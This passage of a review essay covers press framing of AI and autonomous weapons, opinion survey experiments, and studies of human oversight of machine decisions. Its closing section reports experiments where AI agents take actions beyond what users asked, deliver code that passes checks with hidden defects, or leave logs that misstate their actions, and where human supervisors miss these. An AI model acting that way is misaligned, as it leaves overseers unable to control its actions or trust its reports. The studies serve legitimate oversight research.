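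| Study | Nearest thing to human control | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Brantner and Saurwein | "Loss of human autonomy, sovereignty, and control" in 79 of 1,176 articles | One code covers both a general unease and a specific machine that nobody can switch off |
| Crépel and Cardon | "Human oversight" and "human supervisor" among the terms their software extracted | What the articles said about the oversight |
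| Cools and colleagues | Several frames defined partly by human help or lost control | "Control" often means keeping one's job |
| Allaham and colleagues | Loss of control, and over-reliance on AI | The main results merge them with other harms |
| *An Alien in the Newsroom* | Whether AI is the grammatical agent in a headline, and whether its verb describes a human action | Who could have intervened |

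The Austrian figure is the most direct. Seventy-nine articles are 17 percent of those that mention any risk, and less than 7 percent of all the articles. This measures how often the press worried about control, not how often it described it. A columnist may fear that machines will take over without mentioning a particular machine, while a report on a port crane may explain exactly when the operator has to press a button without expressing any worry.

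The grammatical approach looks promising because it is concrete. "Robot kills suspect" and "Police kill suspect with robot" could describe the same event, and a program can distinguish the two constructions across thousands of headlines. But even from the second headline, a reader can't tell whether an officer steered the robot or only switched it on.

A better coding scheme would be fairly easy to write. For each function that an article mentions, coders would record whether the article says who started the machine, whether anyone had to approve the action, and whether anyone could stop it in time. This scheme would have recorded Waymo's silence about its remote employee's directions after the Santa Monica crash. Coders would also need to separate weapons from cars and software, because existing studies use "robot" for almost anything with a body.

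None of these studies includes articles published after October 2024, so their results don't cover reporting on robotaxis, autonomous weapons or AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Robotaxi crashes may well have made reporters more specific, since each crash happens at a particular place and time and involves a company that has to answer questions, but this is a guess until someone codes the articles.

### Headlines, slow robots and a magazine cover

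Because the statistics provide so little information about control, close readings of single articles are useful, though each shows only what one editor or reporter did. Some of the best come from journalists frustrated with their own profession.

*Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You*, published in Popular Science around 2013, examines a Defense One story headlined "Why America Wants Drones That Can Kill Without Humans", which Quartz republished under an even more confident headline. But most of the experts in the story argued against such drones, and one called the idea of solving the crisis in Syria with a robotic weapon "naïve and dangerous". The writer complains that no story of this kind has anyone on the record who wants to send these robots to war.

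The writer also admits doing the same in an earlier article, which included a South Korean sentry tower in a round-up of frightening robots. Other people then cited the tower as proof that killer robots already existed. According to the writer, the tower would fire only if someone ordered it to, a detail that the article left out and that the content analyses don't record.

This criticism of the headlines is convincing, but the conclusion that hardly anyone wanted such weapons is weaker. The writer based it on every military and robotics expert insisting on a "human in the loop", and noticed that this sounded rehearsed, but did not ask which decision the human would make. By then, the Phalanx gun had been able to select targets in its automatic mode for more than thirty years. Horowitz, for one, now argues openly for more autonomy in American weapons, so a reporter today can easily find a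 supporter to quote. Readers would learn more from an article that quoted one, because the supporter would have to explain what the person in charge still does.

Headlines can also make unarmed humanoid robots sound dangerous. Atlas, one such robot, was built for a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop robots that could help after disasters. The Popular Science writer mocks a Gizmodo headline that called it "Definitely Terrifying". In Robohub's *Two media critiques about our future with robots* (2015), the robotics publisher Frank Tobe objects to headlines that are more alarming than the remarks they report. He quotes the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff, who used the same contest to reassure people. In the 2013 round, robots on safety tethers took so long to open doors and climb ladders that reporters compared the event to watching paint dry.

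Those reporters, at least, were not spreading panic, and Markoff was right that nobody had built a Terminator. But slow humanoids are poor evidence about autonomous weapons, because the weapons already in service look like guns and missiles and don't need to walk or open doors. Reassuring and alarming writers who picture a walking robot both make the mistake of judging the danger by how well a machine imitates a human body.

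In early 2026, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* again put a humanoid on its cover, above the words "Deadly Intelligence". The AI-generated picture showed a head that was half human and half metal skull, with one blue eye and one glowing red sensor. Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin argue in *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026) that the image turns AI into a single character that people can fear. The magazine's article moved between language models that hackers had exploited, drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese robots. It did not use the term "autonomous weapon systems", which governments have used in their negotiations since 2014.

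This grouping matters because the person's role is different in each case. The hacker chooses a target and gives a language model instructions, while a drone may have a pilot until its radio link fails. One rule about "AI" could hardly fit both. A cover story can fairly ask whether people can still stop these technologies, but the answers differ, and readers need one for each machine. Researchers also group unlike machines. Crépel and Cardon's "robot" half puts sex robots, driverless cars and weapons together.

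Kettemann and Efferenn write instead that machines "do not simply act", because people develop and deploy them. They offer bank lending as a more typical case, in which a credit officer examines the software's output before the bank decides. This corrects the picture of a machine with intentions, but it doesn't show that the officer ever changes a decision, which is Wilson and colleagues' test for humanwashing. Kettemann and Efferenn also say that adding more people to the process is not enough by itself, and that institutions have to make real judgement possible.

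### From the text to its readers

Even a perfect coding scheme would describe only the text. It could show, for example, that 80 percent of articles on a weapon never mention its operator, but not that readers therefore believe it has none. Vicsek and colleagues, like Entman, warn that audiences rarely just adopt a frame.

Researchers sometimes forget this limit when they explain why their work matters. *An Alien in the Newsroom* begins with the claim that media portrayals directly affect how audiences think of AI and therefore how it is regulated. Cools and colleagues end with a similar claim about frames and regulation. Both claims may be right, but the data are newspaper articles and headlines, which don't show how readers or legislators respond. A member of parliament who reads about killer robots might support a ban, vote for more money to defend against them, or do nothing.

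## Whether wording changes public opinion: survey experiments

Survey experiments test whether wording changes opinion by randomly assigning the wording each person reads. Random assignment matters because people choose their newspapers. Readers of a newspaper that writes about "killer robots" may dislike autonomous weapons more than readers of one that writes about "fully autonomous weapons", but the two groups may have held different views all along.

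### How random assignment works

Suppose 1,000 people agree to take a survey. A computer picks 500 at random to answer a question about "killer robots", and the rest answer the same question about "fully autonomous weapons". Random selection makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording caused the difference.

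The size of the gap that chance alone can produce between the groups depends on how many people are surveyed. If a share p of them oppose the weapons and each group has n members, the standard error of the gap is √(2p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.55 and n = 500, this is about 3 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap smaller than about 6 points in 95 surveys out of 100. A survey of this size could therefore easily miss a real effect of 3 points.

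Even random assignment cannot separate the effect of a label from the effect of information if the researchers change both at once.

### The "killer robot" label

Soon after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013) reported a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*. Fifty-five percent of respondents opposed letting machines make lethal targeting decisions, 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were unsure. Nearly 40 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed. Fifty-three percent supported the campaign for a ban. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, whom such weapons might protect.

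Critics had accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of using its name to whip up fear, so Carpenter tested whether the wording affected people's answers. Half the sample read a question about "robotic weapons" and half read about "lethal robots". A second question asked about either "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The differences in answers were small and within the survey's margin of error. With 500 people per version, the results make a shift of ten points or more unlikely, but the label could still shift opinion by a few points.

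Carpenter and Kevin Young looked at the label again in a study of science fiction, which they summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving an opinion on autonomous weapons, and the other half afterwards. Neither the label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. This may not be an independent test of the label, because the description of the study fits the 2013 survey and Young and Carpenter call the earlier result an "exploratory analysis".

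Young and Carpenter did find that people who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger still when the survey asked about films first. The link with viewing habits is only a correlation, since the study did not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched. The effect of question order is experimental but comes from a small part of the sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Young and Carpenter conclude that most people's fears concern the weapons themselves.

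That conclusion is reasonable for people who know what the weapon does. Every version of Carpenter's question conveyed that a machine would make the decision to kill. That is the alarming part, and a scarier name may add little. The survey did not test how people react to the name alone, as they might when they see only a headline. "Killer robot" could then suggest a walking machine with a will of its own, while "autonomous weapon" might suggest very little. The result also does not carry over to product names such as "Autopilot", which a driver may use to judge how closely to watch the road.

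### Military need and the public conscience

Campaigners cite opinion polls partly because of the Martens Clause in the laws of war, which appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty settles a question. The polling company Ipsos ran two large surveys for the campaign. In December 2018, 61 percent of people in 26 countries opposed using autonomous weapons and 22 percent supported it (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that in December 2020, 62 percent of people in 28 countries were opposed, 21 percent were in favour and 17 percent were unsure.

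In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firm such opposition was. He asked one group of Americans a question much like Carpenter's, and 48 percent opposed the weapons while 38 percent supported them. Other groups first read about circumstances in which the weapons might be useful. For example, some read that the weapons would protect US troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and some that they were not more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause. He used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit, so the percentages may not match the whole country, but random assignment still allows a fair comparison between the groups.

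Carpenter objected that almost anyone can produce support with a leading question. The experiment gave people reasons to like the weapons, such as saving soldiers, but no scenario in which the machines went out of control or slaughtered civilians. She compared it to asking about torture after telling people that a bomb is ticking and that torture will work. Some people will say yes, but they may still believe that torture is wrong. In a comment under Horowitz's reply, she wrote that he had asked people to set their consciences aside while they answered. On this view, conscience holds people back even when something is useful, so a list of uses cannot measure it.

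Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which autonomous weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people disliked the weapons, and he wanted to find out whether anything would reduce that dislike. He also doubted that a plain question reveals what people "really" think. Most Americans have hardly considered autonomous weapons, so their answers may be what the political scientist John Zaller called "non-attitudes", given on the spot to be polite to the interviewer or finish the survey. A plain question also mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons, since a pacifist will oppose any weapon, autonomous or not.

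Carpenter preferred to ask people for their reasons in their own words. In her survey, supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Few of them mentioned foreign civilians, she wrote in another article for Good Authority. Opponents more often cited moral principles. She took this as evidence that the public conscience favoured caution, even if public opinion was divided. Her interpretation separates morality from self-interest rather sharply, because many people would regard saving a soldier's life as a moral reason too.

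Carpenter and Horowitz agree on more than their exchange suggests, including that opinion on these weapons depends on how they are presented. Carpenter is right that favourable scenarios alone cannot show where a balanced debate would end up, but an answer without context is not automatically more genuine, as Horowitz argues, especially when a government proposing such a weapon would certainly claim to need it. Together their results suggest that a nickname for the weapons affects opinion less than a claim about military need. Similarly, a 2018 poll of 2,000 American internet users by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it.

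### Accidents, responsibility and dignity

Three common arguments against autonomous weapons are that they will hit the wrong people, that nobody will answer for their mistakes, and that it is degrading for a machine to decide to kill someone. *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) examined all three in a survey of 999 Americans.

Participants read about a UN-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander had learned of a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose one drone's target, and a computer program would choose the other's "without further human input". Participants then said which drone the commander should use. One group received no information about errors. Three others were told that, based on "previous operations", the piloted drone was as likely as the other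 to mistake civilians for insurgents, slightly more likely, or substantially more likely.

Only 7 percent of the group without this information chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing that drone in one group with the odds in another. Multiplying odds of 7 to 93 by their first ratio, 2.01, gives about 14 to 93, or 13 percent. The other percentages below are approximate and calculated the same way.

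| Information about mistakes | Chose the autonomous drone | Odds ratio against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | |
| Both drones equally risky | about 13% | 2.01 |
| Piloted drone slightly riskier | about 61% | 10.24 |
| Piloted drone substantially riskier | about 66% | 1.24 (not significant) |

This shift is far larger than any the "killer robot" label produced. Respondents were also reacting to facts, at least within the story. Someone who wants fewer civilians to die has good reason to change which drone they prefer after learning which one makes fewer mistakes. A newspaper that reported a false error rate would mislead such a reader much more than one that used a lurid name.

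The first two rows also show what people assume about risk when they aren't given a figure. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. An article that doesn't mention accuracy therefore leaves many readers believing that the machine is worse, whether or not it is. But fear of error doesn't fully explain the preference for a pilot, because most people still chose the pilot when the risks were equal, and about a third did when the pilot was substantially more likely to kill civilians. Some may have doubted the figures, and others may have agreed with a participant in the group without risk information, who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

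Participants had to choose one of the drones, and could not reject both or say that autonomous weapons should be illegal. A person who wants a worldwide ban could still prefer the drone that kills fewer villagers. The 61 percent figure is therefore not evidence that a majority would accept such weapons as a matter of policy. Carpenter's objection to Horowitz also applies here, since the scenario assumes that the strike will go ahead and that somebody knows the error rates.

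A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. One sentence about accountable officers may also be too weak to convince anyone who doubts that armies punish their own officers.

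The evidence on dignity is weaker, because Rosendorf and colleagues did not vary it at random. A month after the experiment, they asked 836 of the same people three questions about dignity, one of them about a machine that carries out executions. People more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But another of the questions was whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is close to a direct question about autonomous weapons, so some correlation was almost inevitable. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for the program to kill.

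In the experiment, errors seemed to matter most, but in the 2020 Ipsos poll the most common objection was moral. Rosendorf and colleagues report that, among respondents who opposed autonomous weapons, 66 percent agreed that such weapons would cross a moral line, 53 percent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 percent worried about technical failures. The two results are compatible, since people may sincerely hold a moral objection and still set it aside when the alternative is more dead civilians.

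The team, joined by Anja Dahlmann, later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China and published it as *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Sensitivity to error rates is therefore not limited to Americans, though Chinese participants were more supportive of the weapons overall. Support did not differ significantly by whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which addresses the concern that the Boko Haram story had inflated it.

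### Progress, doom and factory robots

Outside warfare, most experiments compare hopeful messages with gloomy ones. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested such messages on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 Americans. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that, according to some people, AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Another read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both messages, and a fourth read neither.

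Participants then said how far they supported developing AI, funding it and banning it. On a scale from 0 to 4, where higher scores meant more support for AI, the averages were 2.59 after the hopeful message, 2.41 after the gloomy one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and the gloomy message was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations (Cohen's d). A randomly chosen person who had read the hopeful message would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who had read the gloomy one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages made no difference.

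Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see an Amazon smart speaker and the Siri logo, two friendly robots, a Terminator and the film villain Ultron, or no picture. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, after the hopeful message with the smart speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, after the gloomy message with the film villains. This gap of almost half a point probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups with only about 120 people each. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between those extremes. Still, the highest and lowest scores came from the combinations one would expect, and they are relevant to magazine covers, which usually put an alarming picture next to an alarming headline.

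Brauner and colleagues' experiment on factory robots used whole newspaper articles instead of single sentences, but the effect was no larger. Ratings of the robots' overall value differed by about 3 percentage points (Cohen's d of roughly 0.16). The articles had about twice as much effect on how safe people thought the robots were (d of roughly 0.31). This measure is labelled "perceived risks" in the paper, so positive articles appear to have raised perceived risk, but the averages for the individual questions show that higher scores meant greater safety. Both differences combine the effects of tone and information.

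Brauner and colleagues also asked whether a slanted article changes how people weigh risks against benefits. For each slant, they predicted people's overall opinion of the robots from their ratings of risk and benefit. These ratings accounted for 71.5 percent of the variation in overall opinion after positive articles and 58.3 percent after negative ones. Overall opinions therefore followed more closely from the ratings after positive articles, but this does not mean that those articles were more persuasive.

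After negative articles, risk and benefit also interacted (β = −0.32). Brauner and colleagues interpreted risk as a "dealbreaker", with benefits counting for less when people think a robot is dangerous. The confusion over the risk scale makes this doubtful. If the calculation used the same scores as the printed averages, which seems likely because the test statistics for risk are positive, the result means the opposite: benefits counted for more when people thought the robots were dangerous. Until someone rechecks the data, the claim that negative articles change how people reason about robots is much less secure than the finding that they make people slightly warier.

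### Telling people that a human is involved

Humanwashing can work only if people trust a machine more once they hear that a human is in the loop. In the drone experiment, 93 percent chose the piloted drone when they had no information about errors, which is some evidence that human involvement matters. But the pilot in that experiment picks the target, while many systems "with a human in the loop" give the person a much smaller role, such as approving a target that the software has already found.

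For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey ran in January 2026. Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention". People in every country rated the defence system the least appropriate of the six. Ratings fell more steeply from suggesting attack options to the defence system than between the corresponding non-lethal uses.

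Jungherr and colleagues regard this as a sign that people want human control over lethal force. It probably is, but the survey does not isolate the human's role. Every respondent rated all six uses, and the descriptions differ in several ways. The combat example, which the researchers classify as "human in the loop", describes software that makes suggestions but never mentions a person approving anything. The autonomous example describes software that destroys things, and some of the drop could come from the word "destroys".

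Even so, average support for the autonomous defence system fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents seem far more accepting than those in the Ipsos poll, where 62 percent were opposed. The war in Ukraine may have changed some minds since 2020, but the questions also differ. Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets, whereas the newer survey's question was about a "defense system" on a battlefield, which sounds closer to the Phalanx gun. Comparing the two polls cannot show which explanation is right, but an experiment that randomly assigned each person one of the two descriptions could.

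A similar design could test the phrase "human in the loop". Three groups would read about the same bank software with the same error rate. The first would read only that it refuses loans. The second would also read that there is a human in the loop, and the third that an employee sees each score for ten seconds and changes one decision in a hundred. If the second group trusted the software more than the other two did, the phrase would be reassuring people about a safeguard they don't value once they understand it. The researchers could also ask who is to blame for a wrong refusal, since mentioning the employee might shift blame from the bank to someone with very little control. None of the experiments above makes this comparison, so they don't show whether humanwashing works.

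### After the survey ends

Bingaman and colleagues measured opinions immediately after people had read a sentence or two, and they recommend that other researchers test how long such effects last. The effects might disappear by the next day, or they might grow, because newspapers repeat their descriptions for years, whereas a survey participant sees one once. Long-term studies often lack random assignment. Brewer and colleagues (2022), for example, found that people's use of technology news predicted changes in their support for AI, but people who choose to read technology news may differ in other ways that also affect how their views develop.

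General attitudes to AI may also affect support for its military uses. In the nine-country survey, the belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI (standardised β = 0.63). Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined (−0.02), though it was associated with lower support for the autonomous defence system (−0.17). Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people's experience of everyday AI may influence their views of military AI more than fear of killer robots does. If so, years of stories about chatbots could change opinion on autonomous weapons. But the survey was run only once, so it cannot show whether a favourable view of AI makes people accept its military uses.

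Survey answers also don't necessarily predict votes. Horowitz notes that autonomous weapons are not a hot-button issue for Americans, so many people who strongly oppose them in a poll may never consider them when choosing a candidate. Party politics could also outweigh the effects of wording. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' perceptions of AI were less polarised than their perceptions of climate science, and said that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". If party leaders took opposite sides on autonomous weapons, voters might follow them regardless of the terms newspapers used.

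## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors: experiments and meta-analyses

A rule that puts a human in the loop assumes that the person improves the outcome. Ben Green, whose survey of such policies Wilson and colleagues quote, called this "an uninterrogated assumption". Experiments can test it by comparing the machine's results with and without a person. They are also relevant to humanwashing, because a person's presence may reassure the public without improving the results. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a human made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate.

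### Better than whom?

A person with a machine can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore looked only at experiments that had measured all three. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons.

The meta-analysis put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

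The loss came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, people and machines together did better than either alone (g = 0.19). The gain for creation tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks a person can supply the idea while the machine fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision and the person then made the final choice, which is also how a bank employee reviews a loan refusal.

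The result depended even more on whether people or the AI performed better separately. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

An invented example shows how the same reviewer can improve one machine's results and worsen another's. She reviews 100 loan decisions, each either right or wrong. On her own, she would get 75 right. When she checks a machine's decisions, she corrects half of its mistakes but also overturns a tenth of its correct decisions.

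| Invented numbers, out of 100 decisions | Weaker machine | Stronger machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 70 right | 90 right |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | +15 | +5 |
| Correct decisions she overturns | −7 | −9 |
| Machine with reviewer | 78 right | 86 right |

The supervisor scores 75 alone and the weaker machine scores 70, but together they score higher than either does alone. The stronger machine scores 90 alone and 86 with her, because it makes fewer mistakes for her to correct and more correct decisions for her to wrongly overrule.

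Let a be the share of cases a machine gets right, c the share of its mistakes that a human reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Their combined accuracy is a + c(1 − a) − sa. She improves on the machine only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). If the machine is right 90 percent of the time, she has to be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. At 99 percent, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

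Skill at the task also matters. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the software was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the software, which was worse than the software alone. On the birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the software. The software was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference in results probably came from the people. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to distrust the machine.

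Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow from the meta-analysis. In the invented example, the better machine raises the combined score from 78 to 86, even though the reviewer has become a hindrance.

A stronger reply from defenders of human control is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. The reviewer of the stronger machine prevents five mistakes and makes nine. If the mistakes she prevents are more than about twice as harmful as those she makes, she is still worth having. Someone who wants a person to approve every air strike could accept the whole meta-analysis and still argue that stopping one attack on a school bus outweighs delaying several lawful attacks. Average accuracy cannot settle that argument, though it does show that human review has a drawback.

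Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI. It used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, and obtained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some extracted numbers may be wrong. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person added anything to the machine.

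### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

Medical studies can show in more detail how people respond to a machine's mistakes. In one study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 knee scans twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with software that detects a torn ligament. The researchers randomly assigned which came first. The software showed its confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on it when its confidence was low.

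Automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 mistakes (45.5 percent) that clinicians made with the software. The researchers counted a mistake as automation bias if the clinician had read the scan correctly alone but misread it when the software was wrong. Without the software, however, the clinicians had made about 1,020 mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent with its help, and it corrected about six diagnoses for every one it made worse. A headline that gave only the 45.5 percent would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

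In the study, the software alone was right in about 91 percent of readings. The clinicians supervising it gave the correct diagnosis in about two thirds of the cases the software got wrong, and an incorrect one in fewer than 1 percent of the cases it got right. The clinicians and the software together therefore did better than either did alone, even though the software was more accurate than the average clinician. This is a clear exception to the meta-analysis's average result for cases where the machine is more accurate than the person.

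The clinicians still showed automation bias. When the software misread a scan that they had read correctly alone, they went along with it about a quarter of the time. Clinicians outside sports medicine were swayed much more easily than specialists. All 20 participants interviewed afterwards denied that the software had misled them, so asking supervisors whether they rely too much on a machine is a poor way to find out.

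Other studies have found people much less able to resist bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and its error rate was higher than most hospitals would accept.

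Explaining the machine's reasoning, a popular remedy, has not reliably helped people catch its errors. In a trial summarised in Miliard's *JAMA research*, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw sound AI predictions with explanations, and fell by more than 11 points when the predictions were systematically biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy with biased predictions was 61.7 percent without explanations and 63.9 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

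Whether AI advice helps on balance therefore depends on how often it is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people reading X-rays gained 13.4 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong, though students lost 9.6. At those rates, even the students would gain accuracy overall unless the AI was wrong more than half the time. But these people were using the AI as an aid, and people can benefit from its advice even if they are poor at catching its errors.

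### Supervisors who knew about the bias

People can also fail as supervisors without trusting the machine very much. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination by software that recommends whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

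About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two models at the same low rate. Even when a model clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the generic model still influenced them. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

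In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own researchers conclude that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Their experiment supports this, though the results may reflect participants' motives more than their attention. Participants knew about the bias, but most would have earned more by following either model every time. In interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer that wants its staff to resist a biased model probably has to tell them so and stop rewarding them for following it.

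An experiment on racial bias had a similar result. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés with simulated AI models that were biased towards some races. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices reflected the AI's bias, and that bias dropped by 13 percent when participants first took a test designed to detect their own unconscious bias.

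### Supervising AI agents

The supervisor of an AI agent has to check a whole series of actions, often after the agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect, such as a breach of a less obvious requirement. According to the participants' instructions, the checks covered only basic functions.

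Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of these failures were what *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithms in hiring, calls omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine doesn't flag it. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions made commission errors, where people follow bad advice. A supervisor who can resist bad advice may still miss a problem that nothing draws attention to.

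Better displays may not help people catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. Participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant believed the agent had added three items to a food order because the log recorded three, but it had added only two. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

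Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such requests on 113 people who were not software professionals. In a simulated day, an agent tried to take 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or reject every action let through about 40 percent of these 7. For a second group, another AI model reviewed the actions and let through slightly more of them.

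The third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". About 60 percent of the unrequested actions still went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they usually said yes when asked. Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since a real user might welcome something extra that the agent suggests. But an approval click is weak evidence that anyone has compared the action with the original request.

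Experienced users supervise in more ways than these experiments allow. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers worked. Besides watching agents and reviewing their code, the developers set limits before starting and worked out plans with the agent. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same shortcut that let silent defects through in the experiment. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight. That aim is sensible for someone with a deadline, but it is less demanding than what a law assumes when it relies on a human to catch every serious error.

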